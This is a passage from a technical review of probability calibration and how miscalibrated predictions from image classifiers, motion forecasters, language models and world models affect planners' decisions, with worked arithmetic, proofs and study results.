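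The three newer models were underconfident. ConvNeXt's average confidence was about 77%, so its probabilities implied an error rate of 23%, but the actual rate was 14%. In a planner, underconfidence would usually cause delays or discomfort before it reduced safety.

Hekler and colleagues then tested the models on 97 shifted versions of ImageNet. On a new set of photographs gathered by the original ImageNet procedure, the ECE of the newer models fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points, while that of the older ones rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points. Strong artificial distortion also raised ECE in the older models and lowered it in the newer ones.

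Hekler and colleagues explain their result by noting that distribution shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in every model, but the newer models started out underconfident and had a smaller rise. Suppose two networks are right 80% of the time on ordinary images, one with an average confidence of 80% and the other with 70%. If distortion lowers the accuracy of both by 20 points and their confidence by only 10, the first becomes overconfident by 10 points and the second becomes calibrated on average. The second network's calibration improves even though its confidence falls too little, so the result does not mean that the newer models recognised unfamiliar images and adjusted their confidence correctly. When the researchers first corrected the underconfidence on ordinary images, the correction made one of the newer models worse calibrated under strong distortion.

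The effect also depended on the subject matter. Hekler and colleagues adapted four of the architectures, including ConvNeXt, to medical images and distorted a set of 10,015 photographs of skin lesions. This time, every model's ECE rose along with its error rate. They conclude that the steady ECE on ImageNet came from extensive pretraining on similar photographs, not from the architecture.

### Shifts outside web photographs

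Most of these tests used artificially distorted photographs from the web. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied changes that occur in practice. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, including reading X-rays from a different hospital scanner, classifying tissue samples stained by a different laboratory procedure, and identifying animals photographed in new places.

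Foundation models are large networks pretrained on broad data. Models fine-tuned from them were better calibrated, on both familiar and shifted data, than models trained from random weights. After a further test, the researchers attributed this advantage to pretraining rather than to the networks' larger size.

The training loss also affected calibration. Roschewitz and colleagues combined label smoothing with a second penalty on confident predictions, which halved the ECE on two of the eight tasks compared with ordinary training. When calibration improved on shifted data, it often worsened on familiar data, as we would expect if the penalties lower confidence everywhere.

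The most severe failures come from satellite and aerial images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 networks, about half of them pretrained on images of the Earth and most of the rest on everyday photographs. They froze each network and trained only a new final layer, with a penalty on large weights. The mathematical results on linear classifiers apply most closely to this setup. It worked well on clear images, with an average accuracy of about 84% and an average ECE between 3% and 4%.

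The researchers then added artificial cloud in five steps, from about 20% coverage to full coverage. Average accuracy fell to 34% at the third step and 15% at the fifth. At the fifth step, the ECE of the 16 networks ranged from 32% to 82%, and almost every network was overconfident. Two well-known Earth-observation models had an ECE of about 70%. If their accuracy was near the average, they were about 85% confident in answers that were right 15% of the time.

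The fall in accuracy at full coverage is unsurprising because the landscape is hidden, but the networks' confidence should have been low too, and it was not. Simulated sensor noise had an even stronger effect. Motion blur had a fairly mild one, and 13 of the 16 networks still had an ECE below 20% at the third step.

Pretraining on images of the Earth did not improve calibration under cloud. On the two data sets where every network received the same colour channels, the Earth-observation models and the general ones were equally well calibrated on clear images. At the third level of cloud, the ECE was 44% for the Earth-observation models and 25% for the general ones. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the Earth-observation models have learned to ignore disturbances in the image. When cloud appeared, these models' internal representations and confidence changed less than those of the general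 models, but their accuracy fell just as much. The paper presents this explanation as a hypothesis based on correlations among 15 networks.

Lehmann and colleagues examined 152 papers that introduced Earth-observation models, and none of them reported a calibration measurement, so few users of these models would know about the problem.

### Why the findings differ

The newer studies do not show that overconfidence is limited to older networks. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a standard 50-layer ResNet with the ordinary log loss. The table gives its error rate and ECE on three sets of photographs. The last two columns are based on the assumption that the whole gap between confidence and accuracy is overconfidence.

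| Photographs | Error rate | ECE | Implied error rate | Real ÷ implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.4% | 3.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.3% | 9.2% | 14.1% | 1.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 35.6% | 5.5% | 30.0% | 1.2 |

The ECE on CIFAR-10 is not far below the 4.6% that Guo and colleagues measured for a 110-layer ResNet nine years earlier. ECE can mislead someone who cares about failures. In the table, CIFAR-10 has the lowest ECE of the three datasets, but the network understates its error rate by the largest factor there.

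Results differ between studies partly because training length differs. Xie and colleagues tracked calibration during the training of this ResNet, a Vision Transformer and a language model. In each case the ECE on held-out data reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. The ResNet was best calibrated after about 60 of its 200 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set. It had low confidence on some images at that stage, but by the end of training it was nearly as confident on them as on the easy ones.

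The Vision Transformer in this experiment followed the same course as the ResNet, so a modern architecture does not prevent overconfidence by itself. Hekler and colleagues tested a ConvNeXt that stayed underconfident on heavily distorted photographs. But Lehmann and colleagues tested one with different pretraining and a newly trained final layer, and its ECE was above 20% at the third level of cloud. Calibration results therefore apply only to the tested combination of architecture, pretraining, loss and final layer.

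Findings also differ on whether good calibration on familiar data predicts good calibration elsewhere. Minderer and colleagues found that the architectures with the best calibration on ordinary images also had the best calibration on shifted ones. Lehmann and colleagues found almost no relation between calibration rankings on clear and cloudy satellite images, with a correlation of 0.07 at the third level of cloud (1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation). The range of models probably explains part of this difference. Minderer and colleagues included models that varied widely in quality, going back to AlexNet from 2012, whereas the networks in the satellite study were so nearly tied on clear images that their ranking there could predict little.

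Across these studies, confidence usually fell less than accuracy did. Whether this made a network overconfident depended on how confident it was to begin with and how unfamiliar the new data were. A network that is well calibrated or slightly underconfident in ordinary driving may therefore still give a planner unsafe probabilities in rare conditions.

### Predicted positions

A planner for a car or robot mostly needs to know where other objects will be, which a classifier's ECE does not measure. Even Lane's review of 82 major calibration metrics covers only classifiers and object detectors with discrete outputs.

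The closest evidence in these studies comes from segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image. A driving system can use these labels to separate the road from obstacles. Lehmann and colleagues tested their networks on five segmentation tasks with noise and blur. Calibration got worse too, and by the second level of noise the ranking of the networks had almost no relation to their ranking on clean images. However, these networks label the present scene rather than forecast what will happen next.

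Motion forecasts would probably also become overconfident under distribution shift, since a network's predicted variance reflects its errors on the training data. The underconfidence of recent image classifiers is only weak evidence against this, because it may come from label smoothing and similar techniques, which act on class probabilities and do not widen a predicted range of positions.

Average coverage can hide a motion forecasting model's failures in the cases that matter most. Suppose 95% of cars at a junction go straight on and 5% turn across the robot's path. If a model's 90% ranges contain 94% of the cars that go straight but only 14% of those that turn, overall coverage is 90%. The model looks well calibrated even though its ranges miss 86% of turning cars. A useful test would report coverage separately for each manoeuvre and for how far ahead the model predicts.

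### Language models' forecasts of their own success

A language-model agent that plans a task needs to estimate how likely it is to succeed. The model's next-word probabilities do not provide this estimate, because they measure how likely a particular wording is, not how likely the answer is to be correct. The two are nearly the same for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter, so we can measure calibration there as we do for an image classifier. Xie and colleagues tracked one language model, Llama3-8B, as they fine-tuned it on school science questions, and its ECE also rose during the later part of fine-tuning.

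For longer answers, a common approach is to ask the model to state a probability in words. The usual reinforcement learning for reasoning models rewards only correct answers, regardless of how accurate the stated probability is. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) changes this reward, and its models state one probability before they reason and another after they answer.

The first number should be the chance that the model will solve the problem at all. During training, the model attempts each problem several times, and the researchers compare the first number with the share of attempts that succeeded. The second number should be the chance that this particular answer is right, so they compare it with the correctness of that answer, counted as 1 or 0. In both cases the reward is

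$$1 - (p - t)^2,$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $t$ is the target. This is the Brier score turned into a reward.

A reward for calibration alone could favor a model that is always wrong over one that is usually right. Suppose a model solves 70% of problems and always states 70% confidence. Its average reward is 0.79, while a model that always answers wrongly and states 0% confidence gets the full reward of 1. Finlay and colleagues therefore add another point for each correct answer, which raises the first model's average to 1.49 and leaves the second's at 1.

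The trained models had 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. On a set of mathematics problems, the smaller model's ECE was 52.5% lower than that of the best comparison method, which used only one statement of confidence. Its accuracy was within 2.1 percentage points of the best. On two sets of questions unlike the training data, the method had the lowest ECE and Brier score. Training can therefore considerably improve the calibration of a model's stated confidence. A relative reduction does not show how well calibrated the model is, though, since halving an ECE of 20% still leaves 10%.

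Finlay and colleagues argue that each statement needs its own target. This is clearly right for the second statement, because a target averaged over several attempts would train the model to ignore the quality of the answer it has just given. The argument is weaker for the first statement, which the model makes before any reasoning. At that point, stating the true success rate gives the best expected Brier score whether the target is a single result or an average of several. The average mainly makes the training signal less noisy. That may still matter in practice, and in the paper's experiments, matching the targets to the statements helped most on unfamiliar questions.

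A planner needs the first statement, because it comes before the model commits to an attempt. The experiments, however, cover questions with a single checkable answer. An agent's task may take many steps, and small errors in confidence can compound. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps that must all succeed. If the agent has a 98% chance of succeeding at each step but estimates 99%, multiplying its estimates gives an 82% chance of completing the task, when the real chance is 67%. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes would do better, but its forecast would also have to account for how often it notices them. Good calibration on mathematics questions does not show that a model can make such a forecast.

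### Rare events

ECE gives little weight to rare situations, and it is also insensitive to errors in very small probabilities. Suppose a model always predicts a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision, and the true rate is 1 in 1,000. The model understates the risk a hundredfold, but its ECE is only 0.1%. None of the studies above would have counted an ECE that low as a calibration problem.

Ovadia and colleagues note that the Brier score is insensitive to the probabilities of infrequent events, while the log loss can put too much emphasis on them. In the example, the Brier score would be worse than that of a perfect forecast by about one part in a million. The log loss would rise much more, but only if the test data contained some collisions.

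How many trials would a direct test need? If failures are independent and each trial has a probability $p$ of failure, the chance of seeing none in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To conclude with 95% confidence that the probability is below $p$, that chance must be at most 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

For a probability of 1 in 100,000, this means about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 474,000 trials. The ImageNet test set that Guo and colleagues used had 25,000 photographs. Even if a network made no errors of a given type on that set, the test would show only that the rate of such errors is below about 1 in 8,300.

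A system that only just meets the limit, with a real risk of exactly 1 in 100,000, would have only a 5% chance of passing this test by completing 300,000 trials without a failure. To have an even chance of passing, it would need a real risk of about 1 in 430,000.

The trials must also be independent and resemble the conditions of use. An hour of video at ten frames per second contains 36,000 frames, but perhaps only a few dozen separate traffic situations. Retraining the network changes its probabilities, so results for the old version may not hold for the new one.

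The table shows the risk of testing more common events and extrapolating to rarer ones. It assumes that the predicted and real outcomes both follow bell curves with the same mean, but the model's standard deviation is 10% too small.

| Stated probability of exceeding a limit | Real probability | Real ÷ stated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.4% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 1.8% | 1.8 |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 2.7 |
| 0.001% | 0.0062% | 6.2 |

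A test of the 10% level with a few hundred forecasts could easily miss this error, since the model is off by only 2.4 percentage points. At 1 in 100,000, the same model understates the risk by a factor of six. The real factor could be much larger if outcomes do not follow a bell curve, as in the earlier example of the pedestrian at the kerb.

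## What wrong probabilities do to a choice: proofs and arithmetic

A wrong probability does harm only if the planner would have chosen differently with the right one. Whether it would have depends on the size of the error and on how bad each possible outcome would be.

### A car and an obstacle

Suppose a car's predicted path clears an obstacle by 1 metre, after allowing for the width of both. The car's sideways drift from this path follows a bell curve. The model predicts a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, so contact requires a drift of five standard deviations, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. If the true standard deviation is 0.5 metres, contact requires a drift of only two standard deviations, which has a probability of about 2.3%.

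The planner can either continue or brake. Braking always avoids the collision but causes delay and discomfort, a loss of 1 unit. A collision is a loss of 10,000 units. Continuing is better only if the probability of a collision is below the break-even probability of 1 in 10,000.

| Standard deviation | Probability of contact | Expected cost of continuing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m (predicted) | 0.00003% | 0.003 | Continue |
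| 0.3 m | 0.04% | 4.3 | Brake |
| 0.5 m (true) | 2.3% | 228 | Brake |

The planner continues, and its true expected loss is 228 units instead of 1. A model that predicted 0.3 metres would still understate the risk by a factor of about fifty, but the planner would brake. If the model had made the opposite error, predicting 0.5 metres when the truth was 0.2, the planner would have braked needlessly and lost about 1 unit.

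An error reverses this decision only if the break-even probability lies between the predicted and true probabilities. Here it does whenever a collision is between 44 and 3.5 million times as bad as braking, so the result hardly depends on the exact ratio.

The same error does little harm when the outcome is frequent and minor. Suppose the car also runs over a rumble strip if it drifts 0.1 metres to the other side. The model puts the probability of this at 31%, but the true figure is 42%. If hitting the strip is a loss of 0.1 units, continuing is the better choice at either probability. The error would change the decision only if the loss were between 2.4 and 3.2 units, and the wrong choice would then add at most 0.4 units to the expected loss.

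The error about the rumble strip (11 percentage points) is about five times as large as the error about the collision (2.3 points), so ECE would penalize the harmless error more.

### What a calibrated model guarantees

A calibrated model would not give 3 in 10 million to a type of event that happens 2.3% of the time. It seems to follow that a planner with a calibrated model will choose well, and Malik and colleagues offer a proof of something close to this. Their Lemma 1 concerns a calibrated model $Q$ that predicts an outcome $Y$ from an input $X$. Any function $G$ of the outcome, such as its cost, has the same average under the model's predictions as in reality:

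$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(Y)}[G(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(X),\; y \sim Q(Y \mid X=x)}[G(y)]$$

This follows from grouping the inputs by the collision probability the model assigns them. Of the inputs assigned a probability of 1%, 1% end in a collision, and the same agreement holds at every other level. The average assigned probability across all inputs therefore equals the true overall collision rate.

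Theorem 1 extends this to a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. A policy has the same value (its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less) under a calibrated model as in the real world. This value is an average over the mix of states that the policy visits in the long run. By the lemma, one simulated step from that mix produces the same mix, so a simulation of any length has the right average reward.

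Both results are correct, but they guarantee less than they seem to. A model that predicts the overall collision rate for every input satisfies the lemma, even though it cannot distinguish a safe action from a dangerous one. The theorem's proof defines calibration on the states and actions of the policy being evaluated, but a planner's data usually come from some other policy.

Suppose a car can pass a parked lorry quickly or slowly. Passing quickly ends in a collision 2% of the time, and passing slowly never does. Each action makes up half the data, and the model predicts a 1% risk for both. The model is calibrated, because collisions occur in 1% of the cases where it predicts a 1% risk. But a planner given equal risks will always choose to pass quickly, so its collision rate will be 2%, twice the predicted rate. This is consistent with the theorem, because the model is calibrated for a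 policy that mixes the two actions equally, but not for one that always passes quickly.

The error can be much larger than a factor of two. If only 1 in 100 passes in the data had been fast, the overall collision rate would have been 0.02%. A model that predicted this rate for both actions would still be calibrated, but the planner's real collision rate would be 100 times the predicted rate.

Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, give a bound that includes this effect. It limits the planner's regret, which is how much worse its choices are on average than the best available ones:

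$$\text{Regret} \le \varepsilon \, \lVert \alpha_{\pi^*} - \alpha_{\pi} \rVert + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat u(x, a^*) - \hat u_{\pi}(x)\bigr]$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the typical error in the model's predicted values on the training data, after subtracting the average error across actions. The weight $\alpha_\pi$ is how often the planner takes an action divided by how often the action appears in the data, and $\alpha_{\pi^*}$ is the same ratio for the best policy. The last term is the model's prediction of how much value the planner will lose by not taking the best action. In the example with equal data, $\varepsilon$ is 1% of the loss from a collision and the weights differ by 2. If we ignore the time saved by passing quickly, the bound is 2% of the loss from a collision, which equals the planner's real loss.

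*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a similar result, in which the error in a policy's predicted value depends partly on how far the policy differs from the one that collected the data. A planner has to depart from past behaviour to improve on it, so calibration on old data is not enough. New data and retraining can help. Malik and colleagues' recalibration step would not separate the two actions by itself, because it adjusts a stated probability without using the action it belongs to.

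### Decision calibration

One reply is to require calibration within the groups of cases that lead to each decision. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, call this decision calibration. They start from a set of loss functions, each of which gives the cost of every action under every outcome. A model is decision calibrated for that set if

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(\hat Y, a(\hat p(X)))\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(Y, a(\hat p(X)))\bigr]$$

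for every loss function $\ell$ in the set and every decision rule $a$ that would be optimal for one of them if the predictions were true. The left side is the loss that the decision-maker expects, with $\hat Y$ drawn from the prediction $\hat p(X)$. The right side is the average loss that really follows.

For the obstacle, this means the predicted and real collision rates must agree across all the cases in which the planner continues. It continues only when the predicted risk is below 1 in 10,000, so the real rate in those cases must also be below 1 in 10,000. At most about 1 in 230 of them could then have a real risk of 2.3%.

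Zhao and colleagues proved that with decision calibration, the decision-maker can predict the average loss correctly, and no rule designed for another loss function in the set would do better on average than acting on the predictions. Full calibration would give the same benefits for every loss function, but the data needed to check it can grow exponentially with the number of classes. The data needed to check decision calibration grows much more slowly when the number of actions is limited.

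They also show that the usual test of the most likely class is equivalent to decision calibration for someone who only chooses between naming a class and answering "I don't know".

To correct a model, their algorithm looks for the way of dividing predictions between actions that reveals the largest average errors. It then shifts the predictions for each action by the average error found there, and repeats. They tested it on a classifier of seven skin conditions, with a hospital choosing whether to treat. Before the correction, the hospital's real loss was generally much greater than predicted, but afterwards it nearly matched the prediction. In a related test with 500 random loss functions, real losses fell only slightly, so knowing the risk more accurately improved the choices only a little.

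The method transfers only partly to planners. A treatment decision does not change which condition the patient has, whereas a car's action can change whether there is a collision. To apply the definition to the two ways of passing the lorry, the model would have to predict the outcome of each, but the records contain only the outcome of the action taken.

The algorithm is also designed for approximate decision calibration, with the permitted error set as a fraction of the largest possible loss. If a collision has a loss of 10,000 units, a tolerance of 0.1% permits an error of about 10 units, ten times the loss from braking. To bring the error below the loss from braking, the tolerance would have to be below 0.01%, which requires far more data. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is also computationally inefficient, even with only two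 actions. In practice, Zhao and colleagues use a smoothed version of the search, and they warn that their guarantees apply to averages, not individual decisions.

### Choosing the best-looking plan

A planner usually compares many plans, which adds another source of error. Even if the estimate for each plan is right on average, the estimate for the chosen plan tends to be too optimistic, because choosing the highest estimate favours plans whose estimates happen to be too high as well as plans that are good. This effect is named after *The Optimizer's Curse*, a 2006 paper on decision analysis by Smith and Winkler.

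Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $v$ be the true value of a plan and $\hat v$ its estimated value. Write $c$ for the chosen plan and $b$ for the plan that is truly best. Then

$$\hat v_c - v_c \;\ge\; \hat v_c - v_b \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b.$$

The first inequality holds because no plan is truly better than $b$, and the second because no plan has a higher estimate than $c$. If the estimates are right on average, the last expression averages zero, so on average the chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as its true value.

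The table shows the size of the effect, in standard errors, for equally good plans with independent, normally distributed errors. A standard error is the typical size of an error in one estimate. The first three values come from Smith and Winkler, and the last two from a formula in Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*.

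| Number of plans | Average overrating of the winner |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 5,000 | 3.68 |

Suppose each of 50 plans has a real collision risk of 1 in 1,000. The model's estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low, and one standard error is a factor of three. The planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate, which will typically be too low by a factor of about 12 ($3^{2.25}$). That plan appears to have a risk of 1 in 12,000, which is below the break-even probability, so the planner continues when it should brake, even though the model is not overconfident in general.

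The effect is smaller when some plans are truly better than others. In an example with three options, Smith and Winkler found that the overrating falls from 0.85 standard errors when the options are equally good to 0.54 when their true values are one standard error apart, and to 0.21 when they are two apart. The last two figures come from their 2007 correction. The 2006 paper printed 0.22 and 0.05, which made the effect appear to fade faster than it does. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves a general version: when statistical models are chosen by their scores on shared test data, the bias is largest if all the models are equally good.

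Assuming independent errors is also pessimistic, because the estimates for all plans come from the same world model and so tend to share errors. If three quarters of the error variance is common to all 50 plans, selection overrates the winner by about 1.1 standard errors instead of 2.25. The common error still affects every estimate, however, so a model that overestimates grip on every route will overrate all of them.

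Selection does more damage when the model's estimates are less accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose 25 plans resemble the training data and 25 do not, all 50 are equally good, and the estimates for the unfamiliar plans have errors three times as large. The plan with the highest estimate will be an unfamiliar one more than 99% of the time. Comparing more plans makes this worse, and Kim and colleagues warn that it makes over-optimism more likely, especially for actions that are rare in the training data. Researchers have tested whether planners exploit model errors in this way in experiments with simulated robots.

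Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior expectation, so that an unreliable estimate gets less weight. This removes the bias if the prior is right, but Ben-Haim points out that the decision-maker needs a source for the probabilities this method requires.

### Too few samples

A planner that estimates risk by sampling can also miss a danger even when its model is right. If a plan has a 1% chance of ending in a collision, the probability that 50 sampled futures contain no collision is $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%. This sampling error can look like overconfidence, but it has a different cause and remedy.

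For the obstacle, if the planner uses the correct standard deviation of 0.5 metres, 50 samples would contain no collision about 32% of the time, and 300 samples about 0.1% of the time. If it uses the overconfident figure of 0.2 metres, even a million samples would contain no collision about 75% of the time. More sampling does not correct the wrong standard deviation because, as Kim and colleagues put it, extra simulated futures reduce the variance of an estimate but not its bias.

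Sampling errors also contribute to the optimizer's curse. Suppose a planner compares 50 plans, each with a real collision risk of 1%, and samples 50 separate futures for each. About 30 of the plans will show no collisions, so the planner will almost always choose a plan that appears to carry no risk, even though the model is perfect.

A simple check is to simulate the chosen plan again with fresh samples before carrying it out. The new estimate does not depend on the lucky samples that helped the plan get chosen. If the risk of collision is 1 in 10,000, the planner needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision. If the predicted distribution has a known formula, as with the bell curve here, the planner can calculate the probability directly instead. Neither check reveals an error in the model, because both rely on the model's predictions.

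### Errors that add up over a long plan

Errors can add up when a planner feeds the model's predictions back into it, and *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives a limit on the total. If the model misplaces at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability at each step, then after $H$ steps it misplaces at most $H\varepsilon$ or 1, whichever is smaller. An error of 1% per step could therefore become 20% after 20 steps.

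This limit is slightly too high, because the model cannot misplace the same probability twice. The exact worst case is $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^H$, which is 18% after 20 steps and 63% after 100. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) showed that earlier results overestimated how such errors compound, so much that they were useless for very long plans.

Wrong probabilities distort the predicted total reward of a plan more, because an early error affects every later step. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, an error of 1% per step can distort the predicted total by up to about 2 units over 20 steps and 7 over 40, so doubling the plan's length nearly quadruples the possible error. According to the *Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, this is why some researchers simulate fewer than ten steps at a time.

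A model can also be calibrated at every step and still be overconfident about the whole plan. Suppose the car is 20 steps from the obstacle, and its sideways error at each step has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, exactly as the model predicts. If the planner draws each step's error independently, the errors partly cancel, and the predicted standard deviation after 20 steps is 22 centimetres. But if the real errors share a cause, such as a crosswind, and all have the same size and direction, the true standard deviation is 1 metre. The predicted probability of drifting at least 1 metre and hitting the obstacle is then about 4 in a million, while the real probability is 16%. Testing only the one-step predictions would not reveal this problem.

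### Risk-averse objectives

Some planners guard against disasters by giving more weight to bad outcomes. A common measure is conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over the worst outcomes, for example the worst 5%. The planner takes those outcomes from the predicted distribution, so the measure can't account for a collision that the distribution omits.

In the obstacle example, the average cost of continuing over the worst 5% of predicted futures is 0.06 units, well below the cost of braking, so a risk-averse planner also continues. Under the true distribution, that average would be 4,550 units. Looking only at the worst 5% multiplies the weight of a rare disaster by at most 20, but the model understates the probability of this disaster by a factor of about 80,000.

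With a stricter setting that considered only the worst 0.1% of futures, the planner would brake. But it would also brake whenever a model correctly put the risk at 3 in 10 million, and it would need a very large number of samples to include such rare futures. No setting helps if the model gives the collision a probability of exactly zero.

Robust planning considers a set of possible models and prepares for the worst of them. If that set included a model with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the planner would brake. This protects against overconfidence as long as the set is wide enough, and someone has to decide how wide that is.

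### When the right ranking is enough

Malik and colleagues acknowledge an objection to the case for calibration. A planner only has to pick the best action, so wrong probabilities do no harm if they still rank the actions correctly.

In several situations, wrong probabilities do not change the planner's choice. If two routes differ only in that one clears the obstacle by 1 metre and the other by 1.5 metres, the planner will choose the one with more clearance whatever standard deviation the model predicts. An error that changes the predicted value of every action by the same amount has no effect either, which is why Kim and colleagues subtract the average error across actions in their bound. Small errors are also harmless when one action is clearly better. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* proves that the planner still picks the best action if that action's true value exceeds the next best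 by more than twice the largest error in any predicted value.

Some experiments support the objection. In *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), three models of a simulated robot led to about equally good plans even though prediction errors differed by up to a factor of two. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) reports that improvements in planning correlate more closely with a decision-based measure than with prediction error.

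However, ranking options correctly is much harder when the planner has to trade risk against something else. The overconfident model ranks braking and continuing in the wrong order. Braking is actually better by about 227 units, but the model's estimate for continuing is off by about the same amount, so braking's lead is far less than twice the error.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a general reason not to rely on a model's ranking of policies. It considers policies that choose actions at random with adjustable probabilities. The paper proves that any sufficiently rich set of these policies contains one that a small adjustment turns into another that is better according to the model but worse in reality. The only exceptions are when the model ranks all the policies correctly or scores them all equally. The result holds even if we consider only policies that are close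 to optimal.

The theorem applies to tasks with finitely many states and actions, and it does not cover a planner that compares a short list of fixed plans. It also does not show that a planner will find the wrongly ranked policies or that the difference between them will matter. The paper therefore asks how far ahead a planner can look before the model and reality can disagree by more than a tolerance $\tau$, meaning that each prefers a different policy by more than that amount. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a model that misplaces at most a share $d$ of the probability at each step, the safe horizon is

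$$H = \frac{(1+\tau) + \sqrt{(1-\tau)^2 + 4\tau/d}}{2}$$

steps, where $H$ is roughly the number of future steps whose rewards count. For a tolerance of 1 and a model error of 1%, this gives 11 steps. Reducing the model error to 0.01% extends the horizon to 101 steps.

A tolerance of 1 is too loose for collisions, because it equals the whole range of rewards in one step. Suppose that range is set by a collision penalty of 10,000 units, and the penalty for braking is 1 unit. If the designer will tolerate reversals only up to the braking penalty, $\tau$ is 1 in 10,000, and a ten-step horizon requires a model error of about one in a million per step. This is a worst case over all possible tasks and policies, and a particular planner may do much better, but no test with a few thousand examples could confirm that a model is this accurate.

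A correct ranking is also not enough for a planner with a chance constraint. Suppose a model understates every plan's risk by a factor of 100. It still ranks the plans correctly, but with a limit of 1 in 10,000 the planner will accept plans whose real risk is as high as 1%. If every available route has a 1% risk, the planner will take one instead of stopping.

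## Simulation experiments on planners

Researchers can use simulation to measure how often a wrong probability reverses a planner's choice and how much worse the outcome is as a result. Some keep the planner the same and vary the uncertainty of its predictions. Others let the planner search a learned model more thoroughly, then check whether the plans it finds work in the simulated environment.

### Recalibrating the world model

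Malik and colleagues tested whether correcting a world model's probabilities improves the choices of an agent that uses it. Their algorithm adds a recalibration step to the usual cycle of acting and learning:

1. The agent acts, using a planner and the current world model, and stores each transition (a state, an action and the state that followed).
2. The algorithm splits the stored transitions into a training set and a calibration set.
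3. It trains the world model on the training set.
4. It trains a much simpler model, the recalibrator, on the calibration set.
5. The planner uses the recalibrated world model in the next round.

The recalibrator adjusts the predicted quantiles. For each transition in the calibration set, the algorithm finds the quantile of the predicted distribution at which the real outcome fell. It then calculates the share of outcomes that fell at or below each quantile level. If only 80% fell below the model's 95% quantile, the recalibrator learns to map 95% to 80%. The planner then treats that point as the 80% quantile, and the corrected 95% quantile is higher.

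The agent gathers new data in every round, so the calibration set includes states that its own choices lead to. This partly answers the objection that a model calibrated on old data can still mislead a planner that behaves differently.

The first test, a contextual bandit, involves no planning ahead. In each round the agent sees a description of the situation, picks one of several options, and learns the reward for that option only. The algorithm LinUCB picks the option with the highest predicted reward plus a multiple of the standard deviation of that prediction, so greater uncertainty makes an option more likely to be chosen. If the model is overconfident that a good option is poor, the agent may never try it again. The table gives the average total reward over 2,000 examples.

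| Data | Original | Recalibrated | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (synthetic) | 1,210 | 1,210 | 1,232 |
| Beta (synthetic) | 1,176 | 1,175 | 1,202 |
| Mushroom | 1,429 | 1,676 | 3,122 |
| Covertype | 558 | 678 | 1,200 |
| Adult | 131 | 199 | 1,200 |
| Census | 208 | 604 | 1,200 |

LinUCB uses linear models rather than deep networks, and assumes that rewards depend linearly on the description. Recalibration made no difference on the synthetic data, where Malik and colleagues expected LinUCB to be calibrated already. Recalibration helped on the four real data sets, although the error ranges for Mushroom overlap. On Covertype, the original algorithm tended to underestimate the reward of the best option and overestimate that of the option it chose, so recalibration probably corrected the averages of the predicted rewards as well as their spreads.

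The second test used the shop that orders perishable stock. A neural network forecast demand for the 100 best-selling items of a supermarket chain in Ecuador, and the planner tried to minimise the total of wasted and missing units. Recalibration cut missing units from 17,358 to 9,327 but raised waste from 3,148 to 7,466. The total fell by 18% according to these figures, although the paper's text gives 14%. The original planner had tended strongly to order too little, even though both kinds of loss counted equally. Again, some of the gain may come from raising forecasts that were too low on average.

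The third test used simulated robots, including HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. Malik and colleagues added a recalibration layer to one version of Chua and colleagues' ensemble and retrained the layer after every trial. The recalibrated agent came close to the best known reward on HalfCheetah after about 180,000 time steps, using half as many samples as the previous leading method. It did at least as well as the original ensemble on two other tasks. The plots show only the highest reward reached so far, so they don't show whether any later trials went badly.

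In one of these tasks, Cartpole, recalibration narrowed the predicted ranges in the early trials, so the original model was apparently underconfident there. The experiments are therefore good evidence that miscalibration reduces reward, but they do not isolate the effect of overconfidence, and none of them included collision counts.

### A robot among pedestrians

Serfling and colleagues counted collisions in simulations of a small wheeled robot driving along a corridor 6 metres wide and 40 metres long, with pedestrians walking along and across it. The planner compared 400 candidate sequences covering the next two seconds, and replanned 20 times a second. It relied on uncertain estimates of the robot's position and the pedestrians' future positions. A standard filter estimated the robot's position and a simple motion model extended each pedestrian's path, so neither estimate came from a neural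 network.

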